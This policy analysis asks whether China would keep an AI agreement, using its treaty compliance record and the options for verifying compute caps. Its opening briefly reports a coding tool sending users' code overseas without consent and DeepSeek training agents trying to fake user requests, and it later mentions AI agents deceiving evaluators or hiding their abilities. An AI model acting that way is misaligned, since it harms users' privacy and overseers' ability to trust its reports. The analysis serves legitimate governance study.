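The clearest known lapse has little to do with catastrophic risk. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Z.ai disabled features of its coding tool after the tool had sent users' code to overseas servers without their consent. Z.ai had promised to allow access to users' data only for authorized purposes. It acknowledged the problem and began a security review only after users complained. The same month, DeepSeek disclosed that agents in its training system had tried to fake user requests.

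Two admissions in a month are encouraging, but nobody knows how many other incidents there have been. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) notes that Chinese AI companies face less public scrutiny than American ones and have not had whistleblowers in the same way. The short list of known lapses is therefore weak evidence that the companies behave well.

### The state's part in the pledges

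The government encouraged the industry pledge but did not make it mandatory. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides AIIA, and CAICT, which belongs to the ministry, runs AIIA's secretariat. The 2025 version came from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes that includes CAICT. An official from China's planning agency has confirmed that the government supports the network. But *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the network mainly represents China abroad and imposes no binding safety requirements on developers.

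Neither version of the industry pledge sets a penalty for breaking it. The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", and CAICT said it would promote the 2025 version through disclosure and testing. CAICT's website initially offered summaries of 43 common practices, which Concordia AI considered too generic to show what any one company was doing. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that companies choose whether to register for CAICT's safety tests and that most of the reported results are anonymous. A company that ignores the pledge therefore risks little in public, though regulators might hold it against the company in private.

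Industry pledges in China sometimes become law. Singer writes that AIIA's recommendations in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The safety pledge could also become law, but a recent revision of China's Cybersecurity Law that mentions AI safety created no new binding duties for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

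### Copied models and smuggled chips

Critics often cite two other kinds of conduct as proof of Chinese bad faith. The first is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese company can do this by opening accounts with an American developer, asking the developer's model huge numbers of questions and collecting the answers. American developers generally forbid customers to build competing models this way, so a company that accepts those terms and then distils the model breaks a contract. If it opens the accounts under false names, it is also being dishonest.

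But that contract binds the company, not the Chinese government, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the industry pledge addresses copying a competitor. The closest state commitment is the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking. Distillation would break that pledge only if it counted as theft and the state took part in it or knowingly supported it. Both points are open to argument, because asking a public service questions is very different from breaking into a network. If Chinese intelligence officers hacked an American laboratory and gave its model to a Chinese company, that would clearly break the pledge. China's WTO membership also obliges it to protect foreign companies' trade secrets in law, but an American developer would first have to show that its model's answers revealed one.

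Chip smuggling is even harder to call a broken promise, because China did not agree to the American chip controls. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the controls that the United States imposed on the most powerful AI chips in October 2022 as unilateral. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), these controls and American trade blacklists are now China's main grievance, ahead of tariffs. Smugglers break American law, and sometimes the law of the country they ship through, but Beijing has no general duty to enforce another country's export controls. The ban on North Korean coal is different because China voted for it.

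Both practices still matter for an AI agreement because they suggest that some Chinese developers want better models badly enough to break contracts and foreign laws. A limit on AI development would tempt them in the same way. Smuggling also shows that chips can disappear from official records, which would make a limit on computing power harder to verify. If Beijing accepted such a limit and then allowed hidden chips into the country, the smuggling would become a breach by China.

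### What a duty imposed by Beijing might change

The voluntary pledges give other governments good reason not to rely on Chinese companies to report on themselves, but they are a much poorer guide to what the same companies would do under a legal duty. Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as regulatory compliance rather than as a research priority of their own. The Future of Life Institute similarly attributed the Chinese companies' grades largely to the regulations they work under. Such companies may ignore a pledge that carries no penalty but still obey a law that does. Western companies also seem to respond to legal pressure, since several published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

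Beijing regulates AI firmly when it wants to. It requires companies to keep politically sensitive material out of their models' answers, and it has banned AI partners for minors, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Asia Society found that regulators were paying much less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. That may be changing, since in September 2026 a national standards committee listed AI agents that deceive their evaluators or hide their abilities among the risks to manage. But the document is a framework for managing risk, and Chinese regulators have not yet had to stop a leading company from releasing a dangerous model.

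The pledges can't show whether Beijing would make companies comply with an AI agreement. To do that, it would have to write a rule with clear limits and penalties, then enforce it against companies it is counting on for economic growth. It has been slow to do this for the greenhouse gas HFC-23, where the environment ministry's draft rules stalled while companies complained. The pledges also don't cover military laboratories or secret state projects, where a government might find it easiest to cheat on an AI agreement.

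## How far a compliance record can predict conduct

How often China has kept past promises doesn't reliably predict whether it would keep a new one, because the known cases aren't a fair sample of its conduct. Governments choose which agreements to join, outsiders notice some breaches and miss others, and the people who publicize breaches often have a stake in the matter. Some of these distortions make China look more compliant than it is and others less, so simply raising or lowering its compliance rate wouldn't correct for them.

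### Signing what a state already means to do

States mostly join agreements they expect to keep. Political scientists have used an International Monetary Fund (IMF) rule to try to measure how much this selection effect improves states' compliance records. Countries that accept Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promise to let their residents pay foreigners freely for imports and similar transactions. Earlier research by Beth Simmons had found that countries that accepted the rule were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict such payments than those that had not.

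Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, studied up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that much of the improvement among signatories came before they signed. In roughly the last four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The IMF also tended to encourage countries to sign once they had already removed their restrictions. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixes the effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand.

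Von Stein used a statistical model to allow for unmeasured reasons a government might both sign and comply, such as a real commitment to open markets. She estimated that selection accounted for 31 to 95 per cent of the treaty's apparent effect, depending on how recently a country had imposed restrictions. Signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it lifted restrictions, and made almost no difference after that.

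Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract governments that already mean to comply and also constrain what they do later. They argued that a government may start complying because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing. They found that von Stein's other modelling choices explained most of the gap between the two estimates. They then matched countries that signed with countries that did not, using past restrictions, trade policy, democracy and other traits. In the year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than their matches. But the uncertainty range for that estimate was 4 to 43 points, and matching can't account for unmeasured traits.

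Both studies are consistent with treaties having some effect, though its size is very uncertain. They also cover a single financial rule, so they are a poor guide to secret weapons work. Von Stein's most useful warning for judging China is that the commitment seemed to do little to constrain states once the conditions that led them to sign had changed.

China's WTO membership is a rough test of whether a commitment still influences a government after its enthusiasm fades. China joined when its leaders wanted market reform, but their drive for it lost momentum before 2008. RAND's *China and the International Order* (2018) found that China's compliance with WTO rulings seemed to be growing less complete. But China kept changing most of the measures it lost cases over, so the commitment probably still had some influence.

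### Easy promises and famous failures

Promises that require little change in behaviour inflate a country's compliance score. China passed its 2030 target for wind and solar capacity about six years early, but its industrial policy already favoured building it. A simple tally of kept promises would give that success the same weight as a year of enforcing the ban on North Korean coal.

Suppose a country has kept ten promises out of twelve, or 83 per cent. If eight of those ten only required what it would have done anyway, it has kept just two of the four that required a sacrifice. *China and the International Order* similarly calls judging compliance "a complex and often unhelpful process" because states often sign agreements on policies they have already begun to carry out.

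Publicity distorts the record in the other direction, because broken promises get more coverage than kept ones. Many people who follow China have heard of Xi's pledge not to militarize the outposts in the South China Sea. Far fewer know that China offered significant compromises in 17 of 23 territorial disputes, according to research by the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel cited in *China and the International Order*. Offering a compromise is different from keeping a promise, but anyone who judges China's conduct over territory only by the South China Sea is relying on an unusually bad example.

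Routine compliance is also less impressive than it sounds. *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* quotes the lawyer Louis Henkin's remark that almost all nations observe almost all of their obligations almost all of the time. If Henkin was right, keeping hundreds of minor agreements hardly distinguishes China from any other country.

### What a clean record is worth

Outsiders can count only the breaches they find. Air-monitoring stations detected the CFC-11 emissions but could not have found a small biological weapons laboratory. China's known record could therefore look worse on ozone than on weapons even if it had actually complied better on ozone.

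A clean record is stronger evidence that a country is keeping its promise when outsiders are more likely to detect breaches. Suppose 100 countries make the same promise, 30 of them cheat, and no honest country is wrongly accused. If outsiders detect 90 per cent of the cheats, they catch 27 and miss three. That leaves 73 countries with clean records, three of which are cheating, so a clean record lowers the probability that a country is cheating from 30 per cent to about 4 per cent. If outsiders detect only 10 per cent of the cheats, they catch three and miss 27. Then 97 countries have clean records, and the probability that any one of them is cheating is still about 28 per cent.

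| Assumed chance of finding a breach | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Chance that a country with a clean record is cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 27 | 3 | 4% |
| 50% | 15 | 15 | 18% |
| 10% | 3 | 27 | 28% |

If *s* is the initial suspicion and *d* is the detection probability, the suspicion that remains after a clean record is *s*(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)]. When *d* is close to zero, this is almost the same as *s*, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the clean record.

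A long clean record is better evidence of compliance than a short one if outsiders have a new chance to detect a breach each year. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent a year, a cheat has about a 35 per cent chance of escaping for ten years, and ten clean years would reduce an initial 30 per cent suspicion of cheating to about 13 per cent. But a laboratory in an unmarked building may escape detection in the tenth year for the same reason it did in the first, in which case ten clean years are little better evidence than one.

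The example also leaves out deterrence. It starts with the same 30 per cent suspicion of cheating whether monitoring is good or bad, but a government that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Good monitoring therefore gives other countries a second reason to be more confident.

### Accusers with something to gain

An accusation is good evidence only if the accuser is much more likely to accuse a cheat than an honest country. If 30 countries in 100 cheat, as assumed above, and the accuser catches half of them, it accuses 15 guilty countries. If it also wrongly accuses one in ten of the 70 honest countries, it accuses 22 in total, of which 68 per cent are guilty. If it wrongly accuses three in ten, it accuses 36, of which only 42 per cent are guilty.

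Nobody knows how often the State Department's annual compliance reports make false accusations, but the United States has an obvious interest in what they find. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the 2020 edition found the United States in full compliance with all its obligations while faulting other countries. On Chinese nuclear testing, that edition said only that the United States "cannot rule out the possibility" of activities inconsistent with China's moratorium, a standard that is very easy to meet for a closed military site. But the department does not always accuse China when it can, since it dropped its 2005 finding on biological weapons.

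### When leaders or their interests change

A record that goes back to the 1980s includes decisions by several Chinese leaderships. Xi was not in power when China delivered M-11 missiles to Pakistan, or during its alleged Cold War biological weapons programme. Older cases should therefore count for less, but they should still count for something because the army and the Communist Party remain when leaders change.

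China's conduct can also change without a change of leader. Xi was in charge both when China enforced the North Korea sanctions strictly in 2017 and when it enforced them loosely in 2019. His interests had changed, and that seems to have been enough to change how China enforced the sanctions. Anyone making a forecast from a leader's past conduct has to consider whether that leader will still want the same things when keeping the new promise requires a sacrifice.

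### Whether a lapse in one field matters in another

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argue that states have several reputations and that most lapses damage only one or two of them. Critics who cite trade deals or hacking as evidence about arms control assume instead that a country has a single reputation, so any broken promise makes other countries less willing to trust it about anything.

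They compare a state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then makes a mess of a client's website. If the client hardly knows him, she may decide he is untrustworthy and not let him look after her house either. But if he has worked for her reliably for years, she will probably conclude only that he is bad at programming. Countries that have dealt with each other for decades are like the client who knows the teenager well. By 2002 the United States had fallen behind on its UN dues while still paying its NATO bills, and NATO officials did not worry that it would fall behind on those too.

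Downs and Jones attribute most lapses to changes in the burden of keeping a promise. A recession makes it harder to keep tariffs low but may have little effect on a fishing agreement. They conclude that a breach should lower expectations only for agreements whose burdens rise and fall for similar reasons, and which the state values no more than the one it broke. A government that breaks a promise it valued highly may well break a less valuable one when that becomes harder to keep, but breaking the less valuable one doesn't imply that it would break the other.

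By this reasoning, the CFC-11 affair is some evidence about other Chinese promises that depend on policing small factories, but very little about promises that only the army has to keep. Similarly, China's good record of responding to WTO rulings doesn't show that it would obey a ruling that damaged its security. Retaliation in one field for conduct in another doesn't show that a country's reputation carries over between them. Downs and Jones argue that when the United States threatened to oppose China's entry to the WTO over human rights, it was trying to force a change in China's conduct and had not concluded that China's treatment of prisoners made it a bad trading partner.

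Downs and Jones offer a theory with some illustrations, and they concede that governments may not be able to draw such fine distinctions. Their theory also deals more with reliability than with honesty. When a state misses a target because costs rose, other governments learn something about those costs, but when it joins a treaty while hiding a forbidden programme, they learn that it is willing to deceive its partners. That willingness could matter in any field where the state can hide what it does, so deliberate evasion would deserve more weight than an enforcement gap, even across unrelated agreements.

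The legal scholar Rachel Brewster stresses another distinction, between a reputation for keeping obligations and a reputation as a good global citizen. A state that refuses to join popular treaties may be unpopular and still keep every promise it makes. Some complaints about China, such as that it has long refused serious nuclear arms talks, are about its global citizenship rather than whether it keeps its obligations.

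### Broader views of China's record

The Australian scholar Ann Kent took a favourable view of China's overall record in *Beyond Compliance* (2009, first published in 2007), which examined its conduct in bodies that deal with disarmament, trade, finance, the environment, labour, health and torture. She concluded that China's compliance had increased since it entered the UN in 1971, and that taking part in international institutions gradually changes a state's attitudes. According to a 2008 review of the book, she found that China often went beyond formal compliance to a deeper cooperation that involved domestic reform.

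Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, also found signs that Chinese diplomats and strategists were absorbing some of the norms of the institutions they worked in. But according to *China and the International Order*, he admitted that it was unclear how this happened. Johnston (2019) later argued in *China in a World of Orders* that there are separate international orders for trade, the environment, military affairs, human rights and information, rather than a single one for China to accept or reject. In his view, China supports some of these orders, opposes others and partly supports the rest.

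Johnston's later argument fits well with the idea of several reputations, and is safer to use for forecasting than Kent's broad upward trend. Kent's book appeared about five years before Xi came to power. *China and the International Order* still described China's general approach as conditional support, but judged the trend negative on human rights and unclear on trade. Enforcement of the North Korea sanctions weakened quickly after 2017, which is hard to explain if taking part in institutions had permanently changed the leadership's attitudes.

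### Combining several uncertain cases

The cases can still inform a forecast, though none of them settles it. One way to combine them is to start with a rough belief, expressed as odds, and adjust it for each case. The numbers in the following example are all assumptions, because nobody has measured them.

Suppose an observer starts with even odds, or 50 per cent, on the suspicion that Beijing breaks burdensome promises when it expects no one to notice. For each case, the observer estimates a likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the evidence would be if the suspicion were true than if it were false. A ratio of 2.5 might mean the observer would expect such evidence 50 per cent of the time if the suspicion were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

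The observer might give CFC-11 a ratio of 0.75, because Beijing gained little from the breach and later built lasting controls. North Korea might get 2.5, because enforcement seemed to follow diplomatic relations, and workers crossed at border posts that the central government controls. The biological weapons accusations might get only 1.25, because they are serious but unproven.

The observer then multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn. CFC-11 lowers them from 1 to 0.75, or about 43 per cent. North Korea raises them to 1.875, or 65 per cent, and the biological weapons accusations to about 2.34, or 70 per cent. (To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds.)

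Other assumptions that a reasonable person might make give very different answers.

| Starting belief | CFC-11 | North Korea | Biological weapons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 43% |
| 50% | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 86% |
| 30% | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.75 | Left out | 1.25 | 48% |

Nearly all of the increase in the last row comes from North Korea, because the other two ratios almost cancel out. Anyone who accepts the 70 per cent is therefore relying mostly on a judgement about the sanctions. The ratio of 2.5 is open to challenge because satellites could see much of the coal trade, and Beijing can't have expected all of it to escape notice. The evidence might instead show that China breaks burdensome promises when it expects no punishment, which is slightly different from breaking them when it expects not to be detected.

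Multiplying ratios is also valid only if each case adds new information. Suppose the observer adds the charges about missile exports, commercial hacking and the 2020 nuclear test, with a ratio of 1.5 for each. Treated as three independent cases, they raise the result from 70 to 89 per cent. But all three depend heavily on American intelligence and prosecutors. If one bias could explain all three charges, the observer might apply a single ratio of 1.5 to the group, which would give 78 per cent. Likewise, the coal, fuel and workers in the North Korea case probably reflect one policy towards one neighbour, so they shouldn't be counted as three separate signs of bad faith.

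Critics also tend to choose cases because something went wrong in them. An observer who uses only disputed cases will get too high a figure, however carefully they estimate each ratio. Even a sound 70 per cent would be the chance that Beijing has a certain habit, not the chance that it breaks its next promise. That habit would matter a great deal for a burdensome promise that nobody could check, and much less for one that others could easily monitor.

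### The American record

The United States often ends its commitments by openly withdrawing from them. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In 2019 it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which had banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

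Withdrawing from a treaty under its own rules is not a breach. The Federation of American Scientists thought that Russia had probably been violating the INF Treaty for years and that the United States probably had not. But 16 days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The Federation is harsher on the United States over the Iran deal, which it says the country left and then violated. In 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo nevertheless argued that the United States was still a party to the deal and could use it to demand that sanctions on Iran return.

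The United States also sometimes treats informal promises loosely. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that no treaty required. By 2020 the Pentagon was planning a new nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, which the Federation said would violate the American pledge. But the United States and Russia were still complying with New START, a treaty that limited their long-range nuclear weapons and allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. China has no comparable record, good or bad, because it has never accepted such limits on its nuclear forces.

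In trade, WTO members had by October 2021 filed about 5.8 cases against the United States per year of its membership, and 2.4 against China per year of its membership. Large, open economies attract more complaints, so these figures do not prove that the United States breaks the rules more often. Zhou's comparison of how major members respond to rulings, which favours China, is better evidence.

China's commerce ministry says it has published a report on American compliance every year since 2023 (MOFCOM, 2025). The 2025 report accused the United States of severe violations, including "reciprocal tariffs" that discriminated between countries, and of double standards on industrial policy. Like the American reports on China, these reports are weaker evidence because they come from a rival. But the complaint about tariffs is easy to check, because Washington announced the tariffs publicly. WTO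 members promise not to raise tariffs above agreed ceilings, and generally not to charge one member more than another. The United States would have to rely on an exception, such as national security, to defend its new tariffs.

Counting known breaches probably makes the United States look worse relative to China than it is, because American journalists, courts and opposition politicians expose many things that would stay secret in China. Suppose outsiders learn of 60 per cent of American breaches and 20 per cent of Chinese ones. Six known breaches on each side would then imply 10 American breaches and 30 Chinese ones. The percentages are invented, but any real difference in openness would distort the comparison in a similar way.

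### Is China unusual for a great power?

In most fields where outsiders can check, China does not look unusual. It obeys many rules, resists the ones that hurt its interests and looks for exceptions. *China and the International Order* concluded that its behavior was "not entirely different from the United States' own approach". Both countries have refused to join the International Criminal Court and the treaty against land mines. The use of force is a different question from compliance, but a database of military threats and clashes between states lists 33 started by China from 1990 to 2010, compared with 43 by the United States and 48 by Russia.

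Russia is a useful comparison for arms control. The United States currently makes much firmer charges about biological weapons against Russia than against China, and Russia has admitted to the Soviet programme. China's public record is better than Russia's, but China has accepted far fewer limits on its weapons than either Russia or the United States.

Chinese and American commitments tend to fail in different ways. China stayed in the Montreal Protocol, the WTO and the Biological Weapons Convention throughout the disputes over its conduct, and it still says that it carries out the sanctions on North Korea. The worry about China is that it might stay in an agreement and quietly break the rules, while the greater worry about the United States is that the next president will withdraw from the agreement. The other side can see an open exit and respond to it, but a hidden breach may give the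 violator years of advantage.

Chinese officials therefore also have to predict American conduct. Given what happened to the Iran deal, they would have good reason to ask whether an American commitment would survive the next election, and they might hesitate to give up anything China could not quickly get back.

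## Which past cases an AI agreement would resemble

China's record supports different forecasts for different promises about AI. Beijing would give up little by reporting an accident to Washington, but halting the training of stronger models could leave China behind the United States for years. Four questions help match a promise with a past case: how many actors must obey it, who gains from cheating, how visible a breach would be, and whether Beijing wants the result anyway.

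| AI promise | Who must obey | Who gains from cheating | How visible a breach is | Does Beijing want the result anyway? | Closest past case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report serious incidents | The government and leading AI companies | Whoever the report would embarrass | Hardly visible, because silence may mean there is nothing to report | Probably, though it is easier to receive warnings than to give them | Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention |
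| Keep humans in military decisions | The armed forces | The armed forces, if machines decide faster | Almost invisible | Yes for nuclear weapons, doubtful for the rest | The convention's ban on biological weapons |
| Bar the release of dangerous models | Leading developers | Developers, and perhaps Beijing | The release is public, but proving the danger takes testing | Yes for models that would help terrorists, less so for open models in general | HFC-23 |
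| Cap or halt the training of stronger models | Everyone with thousands of AI chips, including the state | The state above all | Large sites are visible, small ones are not | Probably not while China is behind | North Korea sanctions, or biological weapons for secret sites |

### Matches that are open to dispute

An incident channel looks most like a hotline, and earlier hotlines between the two countries have not always worked. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A missing incident report would be harder to notice than an unanswered call, because each government chooses what to disclose from information that only it has.

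The yearly declarations on biological research have the same weakness. China files them regularly but, according to the United States, leaves out some military work. If China treated an AI agreement the same way, it would stay in regular contact but leave out incidents involving the armed forces. The Chinese government might also not hear of an accident inside a company, and Lim and Kok note that the plan for the channel does not involve the private sector.

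The promise to keep humans in military decisions resembles commitments on biological weapons more than the moratorium on nuclear tests, because compliance depends on what people inside a closed military institution are doing and why. The test moratorium also restrains only the state, but foreign instruments can detect a nuclear explosion because it shakes the ground, while a decision by a machine leaves them nothing to record. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell types of missile apart by measuring neutrons, and that AI has no comparable test.

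China's conduct on the 2024 nuclear statement would be a poor guide to whether it would keep the wider promise. Brookings argues that each government already wanted humans to control nuclear weapons, and that they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. McGuire doubts that either government would give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

A ban on releasing dangerous models would share an aim with China's missile promises, which is to keep a dangerous technology away from third parties. But it would work more like the HFC-23 rule. A small number of known companies would have to accept a cost, and a regulator able to supervise them might hesitate to enforce the ban because of their complaints. Outsiders could also measure the result, because most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download. A foreign laboratory could test a released model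 for dangerous abilities without asking Beijing.

Beijing's interests are mixed here. An article from Tsinghua University calls misuse by non-state actors perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. But Brookings expects China to treat pressure on its open models as a disguised attempt to make it less competitive. If Beijing came to see the spread of these models abroad as a strategic asset, the missile cases would become the better comparison for an AI agreement.

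The comparison with HFC-23 also makes the task look easier than it is. A country that destroyed 95 per cent of its HFC-23 would be doing well, but holding back 19 of 20 dangerous models would be a failure, because once the twentieth was released, people could copy it and nobody could recall it.

The most disputed comparison is the one for a cap on training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest agreement is perhaps START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union cut the forces that could launch their nuclear weapons. START is a useful model for drafting, but it offers no evidence about Chinese conduct because China has never accepted such limits. Its history is also not entirely reassuring, since Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, while alleging that the United States was not complying.

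R Street prefers the naval and biological weapons treaties as comparisons. It argues that the number of parameters in a model, the values it learns in training, doesn't track the model's abilities. That is a good reason not to cap parameters, but most proposals would count chips and computation instead. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) places large computing sites between missile silos, which are big and stay put, and biotechnology, where a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or weapons. A data centre is large and uses a lot of power, but the same chips can serve customers one week and train a forbidden model the next.

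In China's record, the North Korea sanctions most closely resemble the part of an AI cap that outsiders could observe. Like a cap, they required a sacrifice from China, and outsiders could partly check its compliance. Enforcement weakened when Beijing's interests changed. China would be more tempted to break an AI cap, because it would hold back China's own technology, while the sanctions restricted a neighbour's economy. A secret military site for training AI would be more like a hidden biological weapons programme.

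### What outsiders could check

A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a distinctive building, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect sites using more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. They might miss smaller sites. The research group Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

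Small sites matter because developers are getting better at training one model across several places. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a large training run might be split across sites with about 5,000 chips each, about half the size that satellites reliably find. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

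Few companies can make the most advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten think that so few suppliers make it possible to track new chips reliably today, and that a secret factory could not yet produce leading ones. The main gap would be chips hidden before an agreement began. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement if dangerous training comes to need less computing power.

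Chips can also help prove where they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a method in which a chip responds to a message from a trusted server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows the chip is nearby. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip, and a state that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

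Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are doing. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and records 7 million chip-hours of permitted work. Inspectors rerun a sample of that work to check the recorded results, and compare the total with the electricity the site used. If both checks support the records, only 200,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, and the inspectors can ask whether that would be enough for a forbidden training run. They would learn much less from a power meter alone, because different kinds of computing can use similar amounts of electricity.

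Inspectors could also make forbidden training impractical. One method keeps data links fast within groups of, say, 128 chips but slow between groups. The slow links can carry answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that training across many groups requires. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, though inspectors would need physical access to the site.

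### Verification in layers, and what isn't ready

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that a cheat who defeats one may still be caught by another. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

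If three verification layers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 66 per cent. It would be lower if one countermeasure could defeat several layers. For example, a state that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. This is a serious worry in China, where AI companies have not had whistleblowers as American ones have.

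The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research and testing is done. Engineers still need to design suitable sensors and data taps, make chips harder to tamper with, and build computing centres that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development, but they thought engineers could design and test one device for monitoring existing chips in under two years.

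*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western authors published in November 2026, discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that others can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It says that the mechanisms "vary in maturity", and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take further research, testing and discussion with public authorities and companies. The joint authorship suggests that experts from both countries can at least agree on what needs work, though it doesn't commit either government.

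If the two countries agreed to halt training now, they would therefore have to rely on cruder methods. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a halt today would probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed shut. Better verification tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work. That would make a halt much less disruptive, since a shutdown would stop services that people already use as well as training.

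### Replies to McGuire's objection

McGuire argues that any AI agreement would be "impossible to verify". Researchers at Oxford disagree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a workable scheme that relies on special-purpose monitoring hardware installed in data centres, with the results analysed in a data centre that both sides have checked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI agreement would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

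Another reply is that inspection need not expose secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. An American inspector might then confirm that a Chinese training run stayed below a limit without seeing the model. These methods work only for computing that the inspector knows about, so they would not reveal a hidden site.

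Daley is more doubtful that technology can remove the conflict between checking and spying. Even a narrow report on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilize its computers. The inspected country then limits access, which leaves the other side less certain and more likely to demand further checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation, and the two countries never agreed on a full ban.

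Brookings would avoid the problem by having the two governments exchange safety methods and act in parallel, with neither making its restraint conditional on the other's. That works for precautions each country wants anyway, but not for a halt that each would accept only if the other stopped too.

McGuire's claim is too broad. Inspectors can confirm that a known data centre is switched off, and anyone can test a model that its developer has published. His claim is much stronger for military decisions, small hidden sites, and any cap that lets data centres keep running before the new tools are ready. Some Chinese experts also want more than promises. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong asks whether trust should rest on unproven goodwill or on mechanisms that make deception harder and more costly.

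### When cheating doesn't pay

Verification can deter cheating even if it is imperfect. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating, *L* what it loses if others catch it, and *p* the probability of detection. The state expects to lose more than it gains by cheating when *p* × *L* is greater than *G*. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, *p* must exceed 25 per cent. At 30 per cent, for example, the expected loss is 12, which is more than the gain of 10.

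A decisive lead in AI could make cheating worthwhile even if detection were certain. Suppose the lead were worth 60 and the loss from being caught were still 40. Deterring cheating would then require a detection probability above 150 per cent, which is impossible. The loss might also shrink, because a state with far stronger AI could more easily withstand sanctions or threats. If the loss fell to 8, cheating would be worthwhile even for the original gain of 10.

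In these sums, the cheat keeps the gain even after others find out. If detection would come early enough to take the gain away, the cheat gets 60 if undetected and loses 40 if caught. The cheat can then expect to lose overall if the probability of detection exceeds 60 per cent. Early detection can therefore deter a state that would cheat if detection were certain but came too late.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this race against time in a model of a pause between two rivals. In the main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A country that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7, but one caught in time ends up 2.2 worse off than one that escapes. To deter cheating, the probability of detection in time must be at least 0.7 divided by 2.2, or about 32 per cent. If a successful secret advance were worth 10, the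 required probability would be about 83 per cent.

At the 32 per cent threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Governments that regard a single success as a catastrophe would want much stronger monitoring, even if this level were enough to deter a rational rival.

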